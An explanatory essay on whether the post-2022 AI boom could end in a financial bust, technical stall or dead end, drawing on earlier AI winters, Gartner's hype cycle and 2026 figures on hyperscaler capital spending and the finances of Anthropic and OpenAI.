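# Could the AI boom end in a dead end, and what would a stall mean for the field?

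## What would it mean for the AI boom to end in a dead end?

The AI boom is the surge of investment, use and expectation that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Technology companies have since spent record sums on chips and data centres, much of it in the hope of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the strict sense, the boom would end in a dead end if its whole approach could not reach AGI however much anyone spent on it. People began to doubt the boom soon after it started, and those who predict that "the bubble will burst" may mean this, or they may mean that share prices will fall, that the models will stop improving, or that the public will turn against AI.

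ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. GPT-4, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023, is a large language model. Scaling means improving these models with more data, training and compute, the computing power used to train and run them. OpenAI got from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-3 in 2020 largely by scaling. It kept nearly the same design and raised the count of adjustable numbers from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. Anthropic, OpenAI's close rival and the maker of the Claude models, has outlined plans to spend $900 billion on computing infrastructure by 2045, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

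AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A single system that matched professional accountants, translators and research chemists at their jobs would be a step towards it. Definitions differ on how much human work the system must cover and how well it must do it, so people who expect similar machines can still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

In a bubble, asset prices and spending rise far above what later earnings can justify, and they usually then fall sharply in a bust. Internet shares before the crash of 2000 are the standard example. The term describes prices and implies little about whether the technology is any good. In *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, Katie Martin of the Financial Times argues that AI clearly works, but so did the internet, "and it still crashed the markets". An AI winter is a lasting fall in AI funding and interest. Britain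 had one after 1973, when a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to withdraw support. Research continued in only a few universities until public money returned in 1983.

### From ChatGPT to December 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2023: ChatGPT passes 100 million users, faster than any earlier consumer application.
- March 2023: OpenAI introduces GPT-4, and Anthropic introduces Claude on the same day.
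- September 2024: OpenAI previews o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers.
- 20 January 2025: the Chinese start-up DeepSeek releases R1, having spent far less on training than the makers of comparable models.
- 21 January 2025: OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announce Stargate, a plan to put up to $500 billion into AI infrastructure.
- July 2025: Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, becomes the first public company worth $4 trillion.
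- October 2025: the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund warn of an AI bubble, as Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) records.
- May 2026: private investors value Anthropic at $965 billion.
- 6 October 2026: the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reaches its record high, the date given in Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026).
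- Early November 2026: the S&P 500 falls 4.4 percent after voters in the American midterm elections back limits on data centres, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading after a record offering of $81.3 billion, the sum in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
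- 20 November 2026: the Nasdaq, an index heavy in technology shares, drops 5.28 percent in a day and loses its gains for the year, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).
- 23 November 2026: Nvidia's board reinstates Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive earlier in the month.
- 1 December 2026: Nvidia's shares recover to about 34 percent below their October record, and the S&P 500 stands about 8 percent up for the year, by the figures in The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

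### Four failures, and how they come apart

The doubts about AI in autumn 2025 mixed three separate concerns. Cambridge Judge Business School noted that stories about AI bubbles "or even AI winter" had multiplied, and attributed this to an MIT study and to disappointment with GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. According to the MIT study, 95 percent of organisations saw no measurable return on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), which is a finding about customers. The complaints about GPT-5 concerned the pace of technical progress, while the Bank of England and the IMF warned about asset prices. A person could accept any one of these concerns and reject the other two, and none of them bears directly on whether language models can become AGI.

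A financial bust is a fall in prices, funding and spending, and it shows up in share indices, company accounts and lending. A stall is a long period in which AI systems improve little, whatever share prices do, and it shows up in measurements of what the systems can do. A loss of public trust shows up in elections, opinion surveys, and what people will accept near their homes or use at work.

A dead end is harder to see, because a method is a dead end only relative to a goal. Large language models might be a dead end for AGI and still be a good way to write software. They might also improve for years before they reach their limit, so steady progress does not rule out a dead end. The clearest case in AI's past is the perceptron, an early neural network whose limits Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out in a 1969 book. A perceptron that reads its inputs directly through a single layer of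 adjustable weights cannot learn to report whether exactly one of two switches is on, however much money or data goes into it. Researchers already knew that the remedy was to add layers, but nobody knew how to train a network with several layers until the 1980s. The field got past this dead end, though funding for neural networks was scarce in the meantime.

| Episode | Financial bust | Technical stall | Loss of public trust | Dead end |
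|---|---|---|---|---|
| The internet after 2000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | Yes | Yes | Little public involvement | Yes, as a route to general intelligence |
| Single-layer perceptrons after 1969 | No market to crash, but research money dried up | Yes | Little public involvement | Yes |
| AI in early December 2026 | Partial, with some recovery | No clear sign | Signs of it, over data centres | Unknown |

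Expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, could not learn and cost too much to maintain. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and the technical and financial failures made each other worse. By contrast, internet use kept growing while investors lost fortunes.

Shane Croucher, an editor at Newsweek, expects AI to follow a path something like the internet's. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) interprets the November fall as investors' judgment of how companies finance AI, and argues that the technology can thrive even if many of its backers fail. He notes that the selling came in the same week as strong results from Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion was more than double that of a year earlier. Those results are decent evidence that demand for chips had not collapsed, but weaker evidence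 about a stall, because chip sales measure what companies spend on AI and would look just as healthy if the models had stopped improving a few months before.

The comparison is also open to doubt, because the internet stayed useful without each new generation costing several times the last. Progress through scaling depends on rising spending. Croucher himself cites the European Central Bank's finding that free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, turned negative in 2026 at most of the largest American cloud companies, and that they are increasingly borrowing to cover the gap. If lenders withdrew, developers would have to train smaller models or delay training, so a bust would cause at least a partial stall.

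The Irish Times puts Anthropic's cash after its listing at about $230 billion. Spread evenly to 2045, the company's $900 billion plan comes to about $47 billion a year, so the cash would cover nearly five years of it. The real spending will not be even, and Anthropic has staff and other bills to pay, but a leading lab with that much cash could keep training through a market that was closed to weaker rivals.

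The reverse, a stall without a bust, looks possible only for a while. Today's models would have to earn enough, without getting better, to justify what companies have already spent. But investors have been paying for growth, and they are nervous about it. By 1 December the S&P 500's price had dropped to about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest since 2023. The Business Times attributed the drop to worries that growth in AI-related earnings might not last, and news of a stall would add to those worries.

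Public distrust could bring on either of the other two. In the midterm elections, several states asked voters whether to delay or restrict data centres, and voters almost always sided against the builders. Frank Flight, a strategist at Citadel Securities whom Martin quotes, thinks some projects will move to friendlier states, but that finding new sites, power and permits could still delay them materially and raise costs. Delay alone is expensive for a project that runs on borrowed money, and it means labs get their compute late. The earlier slumps in AI are a poor guide here, because the people who lost patience in the 1970s were mostly officials who controlled research grants and could end a programme, but had no say over where companies built.

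A dead end is compatible with every other column of the table. Language models could fall short of AGI and still earn good profits for the companies that make them, in which case the firms that suffer would be those whose share price assumed AGI. A dead end rules out only today's methods reaching AGI, so the question has to be settled by evidence about those methods. The events of November 2026 do not help settle it, and a full recovery in share prices would not either.

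### The hype cycle

Many people who expect a fall followed by a recovery have a particular curve in mind. Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, introduced the "hype cycle" in the 1990s, and it has published such curves every year since for one technology after another. Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, describe it as a prominent influence on investors' decisions. The curve has five phases:

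1. In the Innovation Trigger, a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking, often before there is anything usable to buy.
2. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, use grows but there is still, in the words of Gartner, "more hype than proof".
3. In the Trough of Disillusionment, the excitement wears off as early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
4. On the Slope of Enlightenment, users learn what the technology is good for and suppliers improve it.
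5. On the Plateau of Productivity, the technology settles into wide and ordinary use.

*Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a study of an earlier and largely forgotten wave of AI, explains this shape as the sum of two curves. One is a curve of hype, which rises sharply and then falls back. The other is an S-curve of technical maturity, on which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the limits of the technology. Together they produce a spike, a dip and a gentle climb. The timing and size of the dip depend on how the two curves overlap, but according to the study, the literature offers only a sketch of this.

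Researchers who checked real technologies against the curve found mixed results. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) examined Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They concluded that hype is worth studying, but that researchers could look for a peak, a disappointment and a recovery within older models of how technologies mature, without necessarily keeping Gartner's. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) followed internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that the patterns "vary a lot". It also found that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels affect one another.

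*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites evidence on the other side, a 2020 study of 151 emerging technologies in which most went through all five stages of Gartner's hype cycle. The sample is large, but the strength of the evidence depends on who decided which stage each technology had reached. If the positions came from Gartner's charts, the study mostly shows that Gartner's analysts moved technologies through the stages of their own model. The sample also did not include generative AI.

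Gartner's hype cycle is hard to use while events are still under way. According to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, each phase has indicators that are supposed to help an analyst judge which stage a technology has reached. But the curve's time axis has no dates, so even an analyst who places a technology correctly can't tell from it when the next turn will come. And because the curve always shows a fall after the peak, it will look right whenever a fall comes.

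The boom since 2022 does not fit the curve neatly. In October 2025, an analyst could have pointed to the MIT study and complaints about GPT-5 and declared that the trough had begun. A year later, the S&P 500 climbed to a record, fell sharply within weeks, and had started to recover by 1 December. Share prices are only a rough measure of expectations, so this does not refute the model, but it does show that the curve is little help in working out which stage a boom has reached.

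The curve can reasonably support a warning that excitement about a new technology tends to run ahead of the engineering, and that a period of disappointment doesn't prove failure. It can't be used to predict when a fall will come or how deep it will go. Because its last phase is always wide and productive use, it also assumes a recovery and leaves out methods that stop short of their goal.

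## How did earlier AI booms end?

Histories of AI usually describe two slumps, one from about 1974 to 1980 and a deeper one that began in the late 1980s. Historians agree about the second, which followed a commercial boom in expert systems, rule-following programs that most customers found too expensive to keep up to date. The first is harder to establish because the field as a whole may have grown throughout the 1960s and 1970s, even though government sponsors withdrew money from particular kinds of AI research.

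### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

During the Cold War, American agencies wanted English translations of Soviet scientific papers. In January 1954, researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a small set of preselected Russian sentences into English. Over the following decade, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded research into machine translation. By 1964 they wanted outside advice, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

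ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) evaluated machine translation as a practical tool and presented evidence that it neither saved money nor gave better results. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers worked 21 percent more slowly than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editors could correct the output, but the edited translations cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. There was no shortage of translators either. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators.

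The committee also printed output from four recent systems next to the sentences from 1954, which were easier to read, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the comparison was unfair because the 1954 program only had to handle a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them. He is right, but the gap still showed that sponsors could learn very little about how machine translation would do on ordinary documents from a demonstration on chosen material.

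The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It advised the government to support the study of language by computer as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five research centres. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years. The NSF gave the subject no further attention until 1985, according to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*.

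But the committee's sponsors had started cutting funds before it reported, and the report gave them a public reason to finish. Nelson (1967) noted in Science that the agencies had grown more pessimistic and cut their spending over the previous four or five years. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Georgetown's received nothing after 1963. Two others outlasted the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Total spending was also probably lower than the committee's figure of $20 million over ten years. Hutchins puts American spending on machine translation itself nearer $12 million to $13 million, because much of the rest seems to have gone on computer equipment.

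### Lighthill and the American law

In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, asked James Lighthill, who came from outside the field, for an independent view of AI. He spent about two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that recognise printed characters. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between them, made up of robots and programs that imitated human abilities in toy settings, such as a table top with coloured blocks on it. Lighthill found respectable progress in A and C, though less than researchers had hoped for, and very little in B. Since B joined the other two, he doubted that AI was a single field.

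Lighthill's main technical criticism was that researchers had ignored the "combinatorial explosion". A program that solves problems by search has to consider sequences of choices, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly as they get longer. With ten choices at every step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten steps, and a computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead in the same time. So programs that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones unless programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the problem, as they did for the expert systems of the 1980s.

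Scientists were still writing to Lighthill in 1972 that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he also thought it wise to compare the field's past predictions with its results. He called machine translation the most notorious disappointment and used the National Academy's review of it as part of his case against the whole field.

AI researchers questioned Lighthill's competence. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, remarked that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject. The report's origins are a bigger problem. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite strong. The computing historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the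 ACM, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important British centre for AI. The report is therefore weak evidence that a neutral expert turned the government against AI, though the combinatorial explosion is no less real. According to the introduction to an online copy of the report, the academic establishment lost confidence in the field for almost a decade. The next major British programme came only after a review in September 1982.

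American researchers' main sponsor was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon agency later renamed DARPA. It had given large sums to MIT and Stanford without formal competition or asking for specific results. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research, and a law that Haigh dates to 1973 confined ARPA to military work.

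Congress had passed a similar rule earlier, in *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which denied defence research money to any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule covered fiscal year 1970, and *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined how the Pentagon had applied it. So the pressure on military funding of basic research began more than three years before Lighthill's report came out. Because the rule applied to all defence research, disappointment with AI can hardly have been the cause.

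### Did the field shrink in the 1970s?

Two measures of interest in AI rose during the 1970s, although the usual account of a first AI winter implies that interest fell after 1973. Haigh looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the ACM, the main American society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared steadily more often through the decade in a large collection of English books.

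These figures are good evidence against a general loss of interest, but they do not measure funding. A researcher whose grant has ended can remain a member of a society, and a programmer in another field can join because AI might be useful. Haigh accepts that the few famous laboratories that relied on ARPA may have suffered. Their researchers later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, which may be why the story of a winter took hold. The membership figures are also weak evidence about Britain, where Lighthill's report damaged the field, because they come from an American society.

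SIGART's membership grew between five and six times from 1969 to 1978, but computing generally was also growing fast. Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, his Communications of the ACM column on the 1980s, that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 a decade later, more than six times as many. By that comparison, AI roughly kept its share of the subject.

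The word counts are an even weaker measure. Use of the phrase stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which historians usually call a golden age for AI, so the counts do not follow funding.

Haigh is probably right that no single winter covered the whole field in the 1970s. Some sponsors stopped funding particular work, chiefly machine translation in the United States and much of university AI in Britain, while interest spread elsewhere. If the 1970s don't count as a general winter, the pattern of boom and winter rests largely on the events of the 1980s, which leaves less evidence for predicting the next slump from past ones.

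### The boom in expert systems

An expert system has two main parts. One is a store of if-then rules that record what a human specialist knows. The other is an inference engine, a program that finds the rules that fit the facts at hand and applies them until no more fit. Suppose a manufacturer wants to check customers' orders for computers, and gives its system these two rules:

1. If an order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller board.
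2. If an order has more boards than its cabinets have slots, add another cabinet.

A customer orders a disk drive, four other boards and one cabinet with four slots. The boards fit, so at first only rule 1 applies, and the engine adds a controller. The order now has five boards for four slots, so rule 2 applies and the engine adds a second cabinet. Neither rule mentions both disk drives and cabinets, but applying one after the other leads the engine from the disk drive to the second cabinet. The system can also list the rules it used, so a person can check why it added the cabinet.

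Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University led much of the early work on expert systems. With the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, he developed Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds, and his group later built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. The group then separated Mycin's inference engine from its medical rules to make Emycin, a shell that could take rules from any other subject. Knowledge engineers interviewed specialists, wrote down candidate rules, tested them on cases and went back to the specialists whenever the system made a mistake. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules would be enough to match a good professional.

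XCON was the best advertisement for this idea. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker, to turn customers' orders for its VAX computers into complete lists of parts. The first version had 480 rules. Textbooks and magazines reported that XCON cut months from delivery times. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, though the company had a reason to advertise its skill with computers.

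Investors put money into companies that sold expert-system software, advice and programming tools. Peter Hart, one of the founders, remembered that a new firm seemed to appear every week. Two companies that came out of MIT sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies.

Governments joined in, largely because of Japan. The Japanese government had begun its Fifth Generation project to build computers that people could use more naturally, including through ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for a large American response and warned that Japan would otherwise overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He may well have believed this, but he was also asking for public investment in the kind of system his own companies sold. Britain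 started the Alvey programme and Europe started ESPRIT.

In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress direct military uses for AI, with self-driving vehicles as a test. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were nearly ready and mainly needed faster hardware to turn prototypes into reliable products.

### Why the boom failed

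The main cost of an expert system was maintaining it, as the two rules above show. If the manufacturer introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 adds a board that nobody needs, and rule 2 may add a cabinet to hold it. Somebody has to notice the error, find and rewrite the rule responsible, and check that the change hasn't broken any other rule. A company that often changes its products has to do this constantly, and the work gets harder as rules accumulate.

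Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems by 1989. This may still have been worth it for DEC. Even at $150,000 each, a generous sum for the time, they would have cost less than $9 million a year, well below the savings DEC claimed. But DEC sold complicated machines in large numbers, and few companies had a problem big enough to justify a team like that.

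Customers had expected expert-system software to replace scarce experts, but they had to hire new ones to maintain it. Most companies struggled to build the necessary skills in-house, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Haigh gives this as the main reason the market for the software could not last. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987.

Adding more knowledge did not solve the problem. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, funded by an industrial consortium, set out to enter enough everyday knowledge by hand that a program could learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated the work at about 2,000 person-years. Cyc now has 30 million rules but still has not achieved his vision. This more general goal reached a dead end that narrow systems such as XCON avoided.

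Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems but fared very differently. They too began as a bold idea that many people thought impractical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with university connections sold the software. Some thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Databases probably did better partly because companies could fill them with records their staff already kept, such as payrolls and stock lists, whereas an expert system needed knowledge that existed only in people's heads. Researchers' excitement and early investment were much the same in both cases, so neither was a good sign of which product would last.

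DARPA's programme ran into trouble too. Its speech recognition research went well, but other projects disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. At the end of 1987 the agency gave up on its self-driving vehicle. Its leaders then turned from AI towards high-performance computing for numerical work.

### McDermott's worst case

Drew McDermott of Yale University, who did not work on XCON, had described much of this in advance. In 1984, near the height of the boom, he introduced a conference panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" and set out a worst case for the next five years, which he presented as unlikely. He said some people called it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

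Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, writes that all of it had happened by 1989. That is a little too strong.

| What McDermott imagined | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses as self-driving vehicles fail | Largely came true, though speech recognition did well and research at Carnegie Mellon laid foundations for later vehicles |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, and Japan's government leaves computing at once | Half true: the project fell short of its aims, but it ran until 1992 |
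| Every start-up fails | Close for expert systems, whose industry collapsed, though "every" is hard to confirm |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | True of many companies that had set up AI groups; Haigh does not follow these two |
| A backlash stops funding for anything connected with AI | Too strong: funding in South Korea rose, and American universities went on teaching AI |
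| Researchers rename their projects | True in part: work on neural networks went on as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" |

The renaming had a second cause. By the 1980s most people in the field used "AI" to mean programs that followed explicit rules, so neural network researchers would have needed another label even without a slump. Still, McDermott got the general course of events right without any special information, by comparing what the field had promised with what its programs could do. His forecast would have been much less useful to an investor, because the five years was only a supposition and he gave no way to tell when the downturn would come.

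### What has changed since the 1980s

Most of these cases followed the same pattern. A few sponsors paid for most of the work. Researchers persuaded them with promises far beyond what the programs could do, partly because AI had no products that could attract other money. When a product did reach customers, most of them couldn't justify the cost of running it. The sponsors then stopped funding the work, often after several years of growing doubt.

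Haigh describes earlier AI as mostly academic, government-funded and rarely applied outside the laboratory, and current AI as mostly commercial, investor-funded and widely applied. A committee like Pierce's could not end today's boom by advising three agencies to stop funding it. Many people also use today's products, which was never true of Lisp machines, but use alone does not prove that revenue will cover the spending.

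Upkeep has also shifted from customers to developers. Today's systems learn from large amounts of data, not from rules written one at a time after interviews with specialists. When a language model goes out of date, its developer retrains or replaces it once for all its customers, while each buyer of an expert system had to maintain its own rules. This removes much of the burden that ruined the market in the 1980s, but developers now bear the cost and have to keep raising money for new models. Customers may still lack the skills to use what they buy, which could explain the poor returns in the MIT study, though other explanations are possible.

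The current boom looks most like earlier ones in the gap between promises and results. AI companies again need sponsors to believe in a goal nobody has reached, and both booms relied on the hope that faster computers would close the gap. That hope has a much better record this time, since scaling has produced large, measurable gains and the Strategic Computing Initiative mostly did not. But ALPAC's comparison of chosen sentences with ordinary documents is still a sensible test for any demonstration.

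Private money can also leave faster than public money. Sponsors stopped funding machine translation one project at a time between 1962 and 1975, and some researchers had years to find other support. Shareholders can sell within a day, and a company whose shares have fallen finds it harder to raise money.

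## How much must AI earn to repay what is being spent on it?

Shareholders who can sell within a day will keep funding AI only while they expect it to earn back its cost. Much of that cost falls on the four largest hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. In late October 2026 the four companies planned $720 billion to $740 billion of capex for the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* by Fitzgerald (2026), who tracks their quarterly reports. In January they had planned about $640 billion.

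At some of these companies, capex now exceeds operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before paying for investment. Three of the four companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*).

| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
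| Microsoft | about $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | −$26.1 billion |

A Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) added Oracle, another large cloud company, and covered January to September. The five companies generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow and spent $556.9 billion on capex, the first time since 2011 that they had spent more than they generated. They covered the shortfall, and paid their shareholders, from reserves, borrowing and share sales. A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. Over the twelve months to September, Fitzgerald's four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion.

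Amazon accounts for much of the change. In the year to September its operating cash flow rose 29 percent to $168.3 billion, but Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion, which it attributed primarily to investment in AI. Alphabet's outflow came partly from paying a $5.2 billion European fine and building up a stock of its own AI chips to sell.

None of the four companies expects to slow its spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion only because some suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1.16 trillion, with free cash flow of about −$163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

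A company pays for a data centre at the start and earns from it for years, so negative free cash flow does not by itself mean that the investment has failed. S&P, a credit-rating agency, expects six large spenders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 王. Whether they recover depends on how much revenue the new equipment brings in.

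### A worked example

A rough formula gives the revenue that one year's capex has to produce:

**Yearly revenue needed = C × (s/E + (1 − s)/B + r) / m**

C is the sum spent, and s is the share of it that goes to chips and other equipment. The equipment lasts E years and the buildings last B years. Investors require a yearly return of r, and m is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff.

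Suppose C is $730 billion, the middle of the companies' plans. Suppose also that 60 percent of it goes on equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings that last 20, that investors want a 10 percent return, and that 60 percent of revenue is left after running costs.

1. Equipment costs $438 billion, or about $88 billion for each of its five years.
2. Buildings cost $292 billion, or about $15 billion for each of their 20 years.
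3. A 10 percent return on the whole $730 billion is $73 billion.
4. These come to about $175 billion a year. Only 60 cents of each dollar of revenue is available to pay it, so the companies need about $290 billion a year.

If the equipment lasts only three years, its yearly cost rises to $146 billion and the revenue needed rises to about $390 billion.

These assumptions are illustrative. The equipment share is close to Alphabet's, where equipment made up about 65 percent of spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. The 60 percent margin is a reasonable guess. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps 39 percent of its revenue as operating profit after depreciation, so its margin before depreciation must be higher. If running costs took half of revenue, the five-year figure would be about $350 billion.

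The formula also overstates what AI must earn in one respect. It charges 10 percent on the whole sum every year, although investors would get some of their money back as the equipment earned it. Treating the sum as a loan with equal yearly repayments lowers the two answers to about $250 billion and $350 billion.

Not all capex is for AI, either. AWS received only $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, and much of AWS's business is unrelated to AI. If three-quarters of the four companies' capex were for AI, the AI revenue needed would fall by a quarter, to about $220 billion on the original assumptions.

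However, the example covers only one year of spending. On the same assumptions, another trillion dollars spent in 2027 would require $400 billion a year in revenue on top of what is needed to repay the 2026 spending, for a total of nearly $700 billion a year.

### How long do chips keep their value?

The gap between $290 billion and $390 billion comes entirely from how long the equipment is expected to last. Companies depreciate equipment, meaning they spread its cost over the years they expect to use it, so a longer life lowers the yearly cost and raises reported profit. For the $438 billion of equipment in the example, yearly depreciation is $73 billion over six years and $146 billion over three.

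Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that companies were inflating their profits by assuming such long lives when Nvidia brings out new chips every two or three years. Nvidia's finance chief replied that chips the company had sold about six years earlier were still fully in use. Amazon had already cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of AI development.

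Burry and Nvidia could both be right about the facts, because they were measuring different things. An AI chip seldom wears out within three years, but it loses value when a newer chip does the same work with less electricity, and its owner has to lower the rent to keep customers. The chip is still worth running while the rent covers power and upkeep, so it can be fully in use in its sixth year and earn a small fraction of what it earned in its first. The formula assumes that revenue stays level over the equipment's life, but a chip whose rent falls quickly has to earn more at the start.

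Rental prices are therefore better evidence than the number of chips still running, but in the second half of 2026 they were mixed. From July to September, Anthropic paid high prices for short-term computing power because customer demand had exceeded the capacity in its long-term contracts, which suggests a shortage. By early December, The Information had reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, alongside its article *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). A few weeks of lower prices could be due to the market fall in November, or to buyers waiting for the next chip. If rents kept falling through 2027, a chip life of three or four years would be a safer assumption than six.

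Depreciation does not change the cash a company has already spent. But if chips lose their value in three years, the hyperscalers will have to replace them in 2029, when S&P expects their cash flow to recover.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

The frontier labs, which train the most capable models, are among the cloud companies' most important AI customers. Anthropic's accounts are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to file an S-1 prospectus with the American market regulator before it sold shares. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and most of its figures come from press reports of what it tells investors.

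| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.95 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 46 percent | about 50 percent |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | about $1.09 |
| Compute and infrastructure commitments | $900.9 billion | No comparable public total |
| Where the figures come from | Regulatory filing | Press reports of an investor presentation, partly from unnamed sources |

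Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was 1,127 percent higher than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to extra computing power bought at short notice. The loss would have looked worse if demand had been weak, but Anthropic had more business than it could serve cheaply and spent the money to keep its customers.

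Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes about $94.3 billion of the loss to a non-cash accounting charge. Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes they could swap for shares. As the company's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to Anthropic. The operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $1.26 billion.

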